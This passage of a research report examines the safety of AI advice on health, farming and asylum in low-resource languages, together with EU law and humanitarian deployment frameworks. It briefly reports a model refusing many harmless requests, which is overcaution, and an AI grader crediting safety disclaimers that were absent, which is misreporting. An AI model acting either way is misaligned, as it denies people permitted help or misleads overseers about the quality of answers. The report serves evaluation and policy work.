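The tool did improve the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that the panel rated the treatment plan higher were 1.71 times as great when the clinician had AI help. But the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing or the treatment of high blood pressure. The tool may pay for itself, since it cost 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

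Clinicians again did not reliably separate good advice from bad. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians ignored the advice in 232 cases and followed it fully in only 195. The panel considered the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Better advice may therefore have had little chance to help patients.

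### Rural users who ask directly

The Kenyan results come from private clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu, where Penda already audits care and gives clinicians feedback. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in places with weaker care. It might also do more harm there if fewer people can catch its mistakes. The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, and those enrolled never saw the AI's advice. In Kano, too, trained health workers examined patients and wrote the notes given to the model.

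The Rwandan questions came from community health workers speaking their own language, but nobody received the answers as part of their care. Families who use Noora write their own messages in seven languages, and a nurse replies, so the service provides good evidence about sorting real messages but not about what happens when a model answers alone.

ARMMAN's *How a chatbot builds women's agency* describes a WhatsApp pilot with about 500 women in Jharkhand and Haryana, one of whom valued being able to ask a question "any number of times". Munjral et al. (2026) have published a plan to study a maternal health chatbot in Assam, but have not yet published results. Reports from MATRI's pilot so far cover how much women use the service but not their health outcomes.

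None of this evidence shows whether rural people are healthier or safer when they ask a model directly in their own language. So a charity that sends a model's answers straight to patients can't rely on the Kenyan trial to show that its service is safe.

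## How safe is the advice given to farmers, refugees and other users?

Advice about farming, asylum or household products can be dangerous even when nobody asks for anything harmful. A model may give a farmer the wrong pesticide dose, tell a refugee the wrong deadline for an appeal, or describe a poison as food. Tests that count refusals don't catch these errors, because the questions call for accurate answers rather than refusals. Users often can't catch them either, because they don't already know the answer.

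The evidence is more limited than it is for health advice. Researchers have graded written answers for farmers and refugees, but unlike the Kenyan trial, the main studies did not follow anyone who acted on the advice.

### Checking farm advice fact by fact

The most detailed farming study comes from Digital Green, the charity behind FarmerChat. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning could improve advice for farmers in Bihar, India. Agricultural experts corrected models' answers to real questions from farmers, producing 11,966 checked answers covering 60 crops. They excluded answers that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions. A second expert scored a fifth of the answers, and the two experts agreed on doses more than 90% of the time.

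Singh and colleagues then split each checked answer into single facts, about nine per answer, such as a fertiliser dose or the day to apply it. They tested the models on 1,197 questions kept out of training. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that appear in the model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts that match the experts'. The table gives percentages for some of the models.

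| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | None | 26.2 | 64.3 | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12,000, checked by experts | 50.3 | 53.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 130,000, partly synthetic | 43.8 | 66.2 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 32.2 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 13.4 | 94.2 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12,000, checked by experts | 15.1 | 84.3 | 25.6 |

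Fine-tuning GPT-4o Mini on the experts' answers roughly doubled the number of the experts' facts it included, from between two and three per answer to between four and five, but half were still missing. An answer that gives the right dose but omits how long to wait before harvest can still hurt someone. Llama 3 8B, the only open-weight model the team fine-tuned, barely improved. Its precision was very high because it gave so few facts.

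Precision fell after training on the smaller set. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable because they judge leaving out a precaution to be riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. That is reasonable for harmless additions, but their precision score treats a correct fact that the experts didn't mention the same as a wrong dose, so it can't show how many of the extra facts were dangerous.

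To look for dangerous errors, they checked answers to 200 pesticide questions and counted those that contradicted the experts, for instance by giving a different dose or recommending something the experts warned against. They found about six contradictions with the original models and about three with the full new system. If the two systems were equally safe, chance alone would split nine contradictions at least this unevenly about half the time. Doses more than double the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any test condition, which is encouraging but is little evidence of how safe a service would be if it answered pesticide questions every day.

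The full system also has a second model that turns the facts into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions. With the best of three models in this role, the average safety score rose from 3.44 to 4.10 out of 5. GPT-4o gave these scores without checking the replies against the experts' facts, so a reply with a wrong dose and a sensible warning about gloves could still score well.

Farmers may not have been receiving these answers, because the live FarmerChat service looked up passages in farming documents before answering. Singh and colleagues did not compare that method with theirs. Their experiments focused on questions in English, although FarmerChat's users mostly need other languages. A fine-tuned model also goes out of date, because pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years. Advice for rice in Bihar may be wrong in western Kenya, where the pests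 and rules are different.

### Usage, preference and better tests

FarmerChat had handled more than 1.5 million questions across India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria by the time of the paper. This shows that farmers want the service and that even a rare error could reach many of them, but it doesn't show how often the advice is right. Farmers' satisfaction doesn't show this either, because a farmer may like a clear, confident answer and learn only weeks later, if at all, that following it damaged the crop.

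Experts' preferences are better evidence, though they don't measure safety directly. Four agronomists compared answers to 308 questions without knowing which model had written them, and chose the fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini's answer 65.9% of the time. They had to pick one answer even when neither was better, and they judged overall quality, so they could prefer a fuller answer even if it contained a small but dangerous mistake.

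FActScore, a general accuracy test that checks claims against Wikipedia, gave the fine-tuned model a lower score (0.68) than the original (0.72). Singh and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia lacks local farming knowledge, though they acknowledge that the fine-tuned model's claims may be harder to verify. Either way, a charity that relied on this test might have rejected the model its own experts preferred.

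CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, is working with developers on tests closer to field conditions. *Beyond the model* (Kpodo, 2026) proposes measuring three levels: the model, the system around it and the process for running it. For a question about spraying, testing the model might cover whether the dose is right. The system tests might cover whether the dose is still right after speech recognition and translation, and whether a farmer who reads little can follow the reply. At the process level, the measures might include who checks the advice and how quickly a newly banned product is removed from it.

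Kpodo also wants developers to measure who benefits and who is left out. Digital Green's results show why one average is not enough. The fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini averaged 61.1% F1 on irrigation but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. These figures are rough because 211 questions covered 19 combinations of crop and topic, but a deployer can use them to decide which questions to send to a person first.

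### Refugees' questions in four languages

In 2025, Taraaz, a non-profit that studies AI and human rights, and Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators, tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered questions about asylum, health care, schools and digital surveillance. Eight linguists compared answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish with the English ones on six criteria, including accuracy, practicality, tone and safety. The dataset, Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), contains 655 evaluations based on 120 prompts, or about 55 for each combination of model and language.

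Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* found that all three models did worse outside English. The gaps in accuracy and tone were largest in Sorani and Pashto, and one linguist described some of the Kurdish text as complete nonsense. The charity's summary doesn't give average scores for each language, so it doesn't show how large the gaps were.

In a smaller follow-up, the filter experiment in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, the human reviewer's average score for Gemini fell from 4.53 out of 5 in English to 4.31 in Farsi, and the average for GPT-4o fell from 3.93 to 3.66. Both drops were smaller than Mistral Small's, and Gemini scored higher in Farsi than either of the other models did in English. The small differences are uncertain because there was only one rater, but a refugee service would probably gain more from comparing models than from assuming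 they all have the same language gap.

Two failures from the larger study show how an answer can put someone at risk:

- A person described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, and explained that they couldn't see a doctor because they were undocumented. The models listed herbal remedies in every non-English run. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to give the list and urged the person to get medical care, but it never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.
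- In Farsi, a model advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy.

The first is partly a language failure, because Gemini could give the safer answer in English. The second comes from a false assumption that government offices are safe for everyone, and improving a model's Farsi or Pashto would not correct that. The linguists found the same assumption when a model advised contacting local authorities about enrolling an undocumented child in school. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) lists unsafe referrals like these among the study's recurring failures, along with missing disclaimers and stereotyped assumptions about refugees.

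The study is weaker on factual accuracy. The linguists could search the web, but Taraaz warns that they did not always check the organisations and laws that the models mentioned. This is a serious gap. In the follow-up, the models gave inconsistent appeal deadlines for Italy, of around 30 and 15 days. If the limit was 15 days, a person told 30 could miss it and lose the right to appeal.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the answers, including its own, as an LLM judge. It found 159 problems with tone and empathy, while the linguists found 241, so it missed at least a third of theirs. It also credited some answers with safety disclaimers that weren't there. The linguists sometimes marked fairness as "unsure", but the judge never did.

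Respond Crisis Translation provides human translation and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation, so it has an interest in finding that people are needed. But the dataset is public, so other Pashto or Sorani speakers can check the ratings.

### An insecticide described as a leaf

The most alarming example of unsafe everyday advice comes from Hausa. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (Inuwa-Dutse, 2025) reports that the model described two common poisons as good for human health: Fiya-Fiya, an insecticide, and Shinkafar Bera, a rat poison containing aluminium phosphide. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model small enough to run on a modest graphics card, which makes it attractive to a charity with little money.

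The published replies suggest that the model lacked information about what the products were. It described Fiya-Fiya as the leaf of the moringa tree, and Shinkafar Bera as a locust, with nutritional information per 100 grams. It also gave planting dates for spaghetti and a local cake. Each question contained a false assumption, that the product was healthy or that the food grew in a field, and the model confidently answered as if it were true.

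The paper shows that these errors can happen, but not how often. Inuwa-Dutse used the model's public website and wrote multi-step conversations designed to provoke mistakes, so the study does not measure ordinary use. It reports that the failures occurred in every run, but does not give the number of prompts or runs. The sample size of 61 is the number of people surveyed, 98% of whom recognised the products as toxic, while the rest did not know them. Lemofouet and colleagues say the study concerns a model "deployed in Hausa", which could suggest that a Hausa service had sent these answers to users.

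Inuwa-Dutse blames insufficient safety training in languages like Hausa. That may be part of the cause, but the paper reports no comparison with English, and a model that mistakes an insecticide for a leaf has no reason to refuse. It needs to be trained to recognise the local names of dangerous products, or to flag names it doesn't recognise.

In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, the same model complied with almost no harmful requests and refused many harmless ones. A deployer could conclude from those results that the model was safe and cautious, and offer it to people who store these poisons at home.

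A newer Hausa study, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), does count dangerous advice as unsafe, and it grades helpfulness separately. But Gemini does the grading, and it could pass the same mistake if it doesn't recognise a local product name. A list of local poisons, medicines and pesticides, written by people who sell or use them, would be cheap to add to any test.

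### Recorded losses and missing reports

The harms documented in these sources occurred in asylum cases and involved translation software, not chatbots. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* states that errors in Pashto and Dari led to the rejection of at least one Afghan refugee's claim. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation report carried by the Taipei Times (2023), the charity's founder described another case, in which lawyers missed a crucial detail in a woman's account of domestic abuse because their translation app kept breaking down and they ran out of time.

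The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, has an entry on the damage that machine translation can do to Afghan asylum claims. The entry relies on a 2023 news article about a Pashto-speaking refugee whose case a translator had worked on in 2020. The harm became public three years later because the translator noticed the problem and a journalist wrote about it.

Many errors in asylum cases probably go unnoticed, even though the cases leave documents that a bilingual person can check later. Durdiyeva, writing about human interpreters in British immigration tribunals, found that applicants often have to show that an interpretation was wrong, although they may not speak enough English to know. A farmer who loses a crop has even less evidence to judge by, because the cause could be the advice, the weather, a fake pesticide or a new pest. Someone poisoned at home may never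 tell a doctor that a chatbot recommended the product.

A lack of reported injuries is good evidence of safety only if injuries would probably have been reported. Suppose a dangerous farm service has a 5% chance of producing at least one public report in a year, and a safe service produces none. After a year without reports, someone who first thought the two equally likely should lower the chance of danger only from 50% to 49%. If a complaints line and follow-up calls raised a dangerous service's chance of producing a report to 80%, a year without reports would lower the chance of danger to 17%.

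A farm service could make follow-up calls like the Kenyan researchers' without a full trial, by phoning a random sample of people who had asked about pesticides. If 300 calls found no injuries, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The caller should also ask whether the farmer followed the advice, because someone who ignored a dangerous answer would report no harm.

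## What do laws and company commitments require?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring safety evidence in the language and setting where people use a system. But the relevant rule covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, doesn't mention language by name, and applies from December 2027 at the earliest. The companies behind the New Delhi commitments of February 2026 promised work on under-represented languages, but they face no penalty if they do nothing. How well any law or promise protects a mother in Kano depends on who must produce the evidence, whether it must cover Hausa, and what happens if nobody produces it.

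### The New Delhi commitments

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit on 19 February 2026. One commitment is to share anonymised data on how people use AI at work. The other is on "multilingual and contextual evaluations". According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for neglected languages, while keeping "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

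Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* quotes the ministry's wording, which refers to the "effectiveness" of AI systems across languages. A company could meet this commitment by publishing a Tamil knowledge test, without checking whether its model gives dangerous advice in Tamil. As announced, the commitment also sets no deadline or number of languages, and does not require companies to publish their results.

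Four civil-society and university researchers read the commitment more generously in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026). They call it a clear requirement for developers to evaluate their models in several languages, though they agree that it isn't binding. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also describes the commitments as voluntary.

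*The Big Picture*, a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists eleven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Alibaba and Mistral are not on the list, which may be incomplete. Both publish open-weight models that charities can download, and older models from both did badly in some of the tests described earlier.

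Some signatories have published relevant work since. Anthropic's April 2026 system card reported results for harmful requests in seven languages, none of them low-resource. In July, the Frontier Model Forum cited the commitments in its brief on multilingual testing, which gives advice rather than results. A Hausa or Chichewa service cannot learn from either document how safe any model is in its language.

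Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to run tests and companies to publish detailed results of their own. They also want tests to match how a system will be used. For a reproductive health service in the Philippines, they would test Tagalog questions about reproductive health that reflect local barriers to care, not Tagalog in general. These proposals would make the commitment easier to check, but no signatory has to adopt them.

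### How the Frontier Model Forum would choose languages

In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers sort languages into tiers, because no developer can test thousands of them in full. High-priority languages would get full testing and others a basic version. For low-resource languages, developers would set a "minimum safety floor" and pay for targeted research. The brief doesn't define the floor, so a developer could meet it with almost any test.

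Developers would choose high-priority languages by number of speakers, variety of language families and scripts, the presence of dangerous groups, and the resources available. The last criterion disadvantages the languages that most need attention, because languages with few datasets and reviewers are more likely to end up in the lowest tier.

The brief concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks, which is why it considers where attackers live. A maternal health service would need different criteria, such as how many people rely on the answers and whether a nurse can correct them. The Forum recommends covering more languages for attempts to trick a model, since an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

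The Forum's advice is optional, but its recommendations on reporting would help any deployer. It advises developers to give results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, and to show how often reviewers disagreed. It also advises them to test the model and the finished product separately, to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from a filter. The Forum calls government AI safety institutes natural partners for tests by native speakers, which suggests one way to pay for them.

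### What EU law requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has applied in stages since 2025. It covers anyone who puts a model or AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It also covers deployers based in the EU and foreign deployers whose system's output is used there. A Nigerian charity serving mothers in Kano is therefore outside its scope, but a German charity running the same service might be covered, because the rule for deployers based in the EU has no condition about where their users live.

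The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Gemma, from a system built with it, such as a health chatbot. A "provider" is anyone who develops either one and offers it under their own name, even for free, so a charity that builds its own chatbot can be both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model developers to keep technical documents that include their test results, and to explain the model's abilities and limits to anyone building a system with it. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 53 doesn't specify which languages they should test, so a developer that tested only in English and reported this accurately could comply.

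Open-source developers don't have to provide the technical documents or the explanation for system builders. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and instructions under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. A downloadable model may not qualify if its licence restricts use. The exemption makes releasing models cheaper, but it also removes a duty to inform the organisations that rely on those models most.

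The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must test for serious risks, try to provoke failures, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But the duty concerns risks "at Union level", so a failure that harms only people in northern Nigeria would probably not count, however many it affected.

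These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These older models include Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, which several of the services and national models described earlier depend on.

### When an adapter becomes responsible

Under the Commission's guidelines, an organisation that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if its extra training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it must document only its own changes and data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

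When an adapter trains all the parameters of a model, the computing needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Dividing the new tokens by the original ones therefore gives a good estimate:

- Jacaranda's 321 million tokens of Swahili were about 0.016% of the roughly 2 trillion that Meta had used for Llama 2.
- CENIA's 300 billion tokens for LatamGPT were about 2% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta had used for Llama 3.1.

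Even a project to build a model for a whole continent falls far below the 33% computing threshold. Yet Hawkins and colleagues found that training on a thousand harmless examples could more than double a small model's compliance with harmful requests. Although computing is a reasonable measure of how much work went into adapting a model, it is a poor guide to how much the model's safety changed.

A separate rule covers high-risk systems. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, anyone who puts their own name on such a system or substantially modifies it becomes its provider. The same applies to anyone who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. The computing threshold doesn't apply here, so a charity that never retrained a model could take on a provider's duties by using a general chatbot to sort emergency patients.

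The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the new provider more help. The original provider must hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Countries must set penalties for breaking these duties. But the duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could do this with one sentence in its terms of use, and a charity that ignored it would have no right to the help.

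### High-risk uses and public bodies

High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, assessing asylum applications for the authorities, and sorting patients in emergency care. A charity's chatbot that only explains asylum rules would probably not count as high-risk, even though a wrong deadline could lead someone to miss their chance to appeal. Its provider would still have to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and the charity would have to support its staff in learning about AI, but neither duty requires testing the chatbot in Farsi or Pashto.

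For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of that use. If a provider doesn't train a model, these requirements still apply to its test data.

This article is the strongest basis in the Act for requiring tests in a neglected language. A provider selling an emergency triage system for Pashto speakers in Germany would struggle to defend a test set containing only German. But the article does not mention language, and a provider could argue that it intended the system for German speakers, even if a clinic uses it with every patient. The outcome would depend partly on how the provider described the system's purpose in writing.

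Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess the risks of most kinds of high-risk system before they first use them. They must describe how they will use the system, who might be harmed and how, how staff will supervise it, and how people can complain, and then send the results to a regulator. A careful authority would notice that many of its users speak Sorani and that nobody had tested the system in that language, but the article doesn't require it to test the model. It also lets the authority rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases.

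*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so a member country could impose stricter checks on public deployers. But the rules for providers are the same across the EU to keep trade open. If that is right, Italy could require its own agencies to test a chatbot in Arabic before using it, but could not as easily require every company selling one to do the same.

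The Act's highest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses, such as certain kinds of manipulation, according to VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*. The maximum for breaking most duties for high-risk AI systems is €15 million or 3%.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed above, but the July amendment postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The new dates are:

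| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as benefits, asylum and emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already in use on the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. An authority that introduces a triage system in November 2027 and does not change its design would have almost three years to comply. Some of the people most likely to speak a neglected language in Europe, such as asylum seekers, may depend on these older public systems.

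### Health assistants as medical devices

A health assistant may also come under medical-device law, which often applies to software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease. The EU has such rules, India brought medical software under its device rules in 2020, and Brazil's health regulator adopted a resolution on such software in 2022. Under the EU rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, so it will usually count as high-risk under the AI Act as well.

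Whether the rules apply depends largely on what the maker says the software is for. A tool that tells a nurse which patient to see first looks much more like a medical device than one that sends general tips about pregnancy. PROMPTS does some of each, because it answers routine questions and picks out urgent ones. A maker can therefore reduce its legal duties by describing a service as "health information", although a mother may use the answers in the same way whatever the label.

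Medical device law requires evidence that a product works for its stated purpose. If a maker states that its assistant is for Hausa-speaking mothers, evidence from English-speaking patients should not be enough. If it states only that the assistant is for pregnant women, it is less clear whether the maker must test it in Hausa. A regulator could remove much of the doubt by asking every applicant to list the languages its product supports and show test results for each.

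### India, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil

At the end of 2025, none of these four countries had a general AI law in force. They did have data protection laws, which bind charities as well as companies. Their governments had also published AI strategies or were considering bills.

| Country | Data law and highest fine | AI policy or bill by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023: 2.5 billion rupees | Voluntary governance guidelines, November 2025 |
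| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019: 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | National strategy for 2025–2030 |
| Nigeria | Data Protection Act, 2023: 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | Draft national strategy, August 2024 |
| Brazil | General data protection law, 2018: 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais | Bill approved by the Senate, December 2024 |

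A strategy does not impose duties on deployers, and a bill does so only once it becomes law. Legislatures can pass bills quickly, so deployers should check the current law in their own country. Brazil's bill matters most here because the Senate's version would impose duties on high-risk AI in general, much as the EU does.

The data laws provide for impact assessments for at least some risky uses of personal data. A health service that collects messages about pregnancy may well need one. The assessment should cover who can read the messages and what the service does with them. It might also mention the danger of wrong advice, but none of the four laws requires a test of the model's answers in the user's language.

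India's data law requires an organisation that asks for someone's consent to offer its notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The government gave organisations 18 months from November 2025 to meet most of the law's duties. A health service could therefore have to explain its privacy terms in Assamese without having to show that its advice in Assamese is safe. The language rule doesn't cover Bhojpuri, which has tens of millions of speakers but isn't on the constitutional list.

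The rule is still a useful model for a safety law because it specifies the languages and the organisation responsible, and a regulator can impose a fine. A similar law could require a deployer to publish test results for each language in which it advertises a health service. Testing would cost much more than translating a notice, though, and without public money the requirement could lead small services to drop languages.

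### Technical standards and benchmarks

A formal standard could settle what a vague law requires. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and companies that follow one can presume that they comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. Davenport (2025), who convenes the European working group on data, set out the group's starting point in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, which opens with the same broad wording about representative data. If the final standard requires providers to report test results by language, Article 10 will have practical force for Pashto speakers. Without that requirement, many providers will probably test only in the largest languages.

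ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, requires a process for assessing risks, and an outside auditor can certify that the process exists. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for answers in Swahili or any other language, so a deployer can learn little from a certificate alone about a model's safety in a particular language.

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more specific about models and covers 12 areas of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, AILuminate assessed models in Chinese, English and French in July 2026, with Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Malay and Tamil planned. The additions would be a real improvement for India and Southeast Asia, but the list includes no African languages, though some people in Africa speak English or French.

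A benchmark also imposes no duty by itself. A government or donor could impose one by requiring a minimum score in its contracts, and it would then have to pay for a version of the benchmark in the languages its users speak. Otherwise, suppliers would have a strong incentive to submit an English score.

### One wrong answer and three organisations

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and says it tested the model's safety only in English. A university trains it on 300 million tokens of Hausa text and publishes the result with a warning that users must do their own safety testing. A charity in northern Nigeria then builds a text line with the adapted model, tries it out in English and launches it. A woman writes in Hausa that she has been bleeding heavily since giving birth, and the model tells her to rest.

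The developer disclosed the limits of its tests, and the university passed on a warning. The EU's rules don't cover the charity's service in Nigeria, and even if they did, the university's training would be far below the one-third threshold. Nigeria's data law governs how the charity handles the woman's message, but not whether the reply is medically right. She might have a claim for negligence or under consumer law. To win, she would have to show that the developer, the university or the charity owed her a duty of care and that its failure caused her injury. Each can point to something another should have done.

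If the charity launched the same service in Italy in 2028, its duties would depend on how the law classified the service. It would still need no test in Hausa if the service counted as general information. If it counted as emergency triage, the charity would be a provider and would need test data that represented Hausa-speaking mothers. It would also need a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and access it required. This rule applies to suppliers of general-purpose models even if they use an open-source licence, but the Act doesn't specify how a small charity that downloaded a file would get a large company to sign. The charity had the least money of the three to pay for the tests, but it could face the fine if it went ahead without them.

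## What standards exist for charities and public bodies that deploy AI?

SAFE AI, a free framework for humanitarian organisations, treats poor coverage of users' languages as a reason not to launch a service. That is more direct than anything in the EU's AI Act. But SAFE AI is voluntary and sets no pass mark, and no independent body yet checks whether a charity has met it. CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed it with Humanitarian AI Advisory and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The British government paid for the work.

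### Four stages and three tiers

Version 1.1 of *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, May 2026) sets out three risk tiers and four stages, in which an organisation defines the problem, designs a system, develops it, and then deploys and monitors it. Each stage has a decision gate, where the organisation decides whether to continue, redesign, pause or stop. Under the framework, the team that builds the system should not also approve it. Version 1.2 replaced version 1.1 in August and has the same stages and tiers, according to CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page.

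The tier depends on what could go wrong, not on the size of the organisation. Tier 1 covers internal uses such as summarising notes, and the paperwork takes a day or two. Tier 2 covers uses where AI influences decisions, such as who receives aid first, but people oversee it. Tier 3 covers anything that directly affects people's access to assistance, protection or information, so a health or asylum chatbot belongs there even if a very small charity runs it.

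Two documents contain most of the evidence. The impact assessment is a set of questions that the team answers before the first two gates. The transparency card is a running record of decisions, risks, test results and the people responsible. *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) provides templates for both.

### An invented service at the first two gates

Suppose a charity working in a refugee settlement in north-western Uganda wants to offer 8,000 women a WhatsApp assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns in English, Juba Arabic and Nuer.

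At the first gate, the charity must show that the problem appears in its existing needs assessments and describe it without mentioning AI. For example, it could write "Women wait days for a nurse to answer simple questions" but not "we need a chatbot". The charity also needs evidence that AI would help in this settlement, consent for any data it uses, and a named, accountable person. Finally, it needs a list of the languages the women speak and write, and an early indication that a model can handle each one.

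The charity should pause, redesign or stop if any of these conditions applies and it can't fix the problem:

- People have no accessible way to challenge a mistake or seek a remedy.
- Nobody is clearly accountable for the system.
- The system reuses personal data in ways people would not expect.
- It significantly affects people who can't refuse or leave.
- It replaces human judgement that the service needs.
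- The main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or pressure from donors, with no clear evidence of benefit.

Two of these conditions are difficult for almost any poorly funded service to meet. People who depend on aid can rarely refuse it, and charities often consider AI because they are short of money. The Ugandan charity could meet the first condition by keeping its nurses' phone line open to women who don't want to use the assistant. To meet the second, it would have to show that women would get better or faster answers, not only cheaper ones. If the charity decides against AI, SAFE AI counts that as a success, provided the charity records its reasons, its alternative and what would have to change.

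The charity must pass the second gate before it builds anything. To pass, it must have chosen a small local model, a lightweight model that can run on a phone, an open-weight model or a commercial one, and tested it in the users' languages. It must also show that women in the settlement have influenced the design. If they have no real influence over a Tier 3 system, the charity should not deploy it.

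In a hypothetical test, fluent speakers review the model's answers to 100 questions in each language and judge 94 acceptable in English, 81 in Juba Arabic and 38 in Nuer. The average, 71%, doesn't represent the model's performance in any of the three languages. McElhinney and colleagues list inadequate language coverage among the reasons not to proceed, so the charity should not launch this version in Nuer. They don't give a minimum score, so the charity has to decide for itself whether 81% is good enough in Juba Arabic.

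Leaving out Nuer would create another problem, because SAFE AI also rules out systems that exclude a group in ways the organisation can't detect and correct. The charity could pay a Nuer-speaking midwife to record messages and take calls, then check whether Nuer speakers get help as often as other women. That would cost more than launching a bad Nuer version or ignoring the language.

The guidance also warns that translation alone can't fix a model that doesn't work in a language. This is too sweeping for some tasks, since Noora Health's system in India translates messages into English and catches most emergencies. But nurses write the replies, so the system's success doesn't show that a model could safely answer women through translation.

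### How much may the model answer alone?

McElhinney and colleagues advise limiting a Tier 3 chatbot's generated answers to low-risk subjects, such as office hours. On more sensitive subjects, the chatbot should give users fixed text that an expert has checked. For high-risk subjects, such as mental health advice, they recommend refusing to use generated answers and offering an alternative without AI. Elsewhere in the guidance, they say organisations should treat Tier 3 output only as a recommendation to a human expert.

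PROMPTS would not comply with this advice, because in 2025 its model answered 7,000 to 8,400 questions a day on its own. If a nurse spent one minute approving each answer, the work would take 117 to 140 hours a day. The service had about a dozen nurses in total and would need 15 to 18 more, working eight-hour days.

The advice is non-binding guidance on reducing risk, so a charity can depart from it, but would then need to explain on its transparency card why the answers are safe enough without a nurse. The Ugandan charity might let the model answer questions about clinic hours, use fixed replies for danger signs, and have a nurse approve everything else.

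### Testing, launch and monitoring

The third gate comes after the charity has built the system but before women start to rely on it. Women who speak each language must test it, because they can notice mistranslations, dropped negations and a lack of context that engineers would miss. A reply that changes "do not wait until morning" to "wait until morning" could kill someone even though every other word is right. If the charity can't fix a problem the women find, it must consider that problem when deciding whether to launch.

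The charity must also consider seven qualities from a US government framework for managing AI risk, including reliability, safety and fairness. Its test questions must differ from the training data, represent the people who will use the service, and include dangerous situations. It rates each remaining risk as low, medium or high, and senior staff must review any high rating before approving the launch.

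Before approval, the organisation must also choose its measures and set the lowest acceptable result for each, so that it can recognise a decline later. For this service, that should mean separate minimums for English and Juba Arabic. The card must name the person who can pause or shut down the system.

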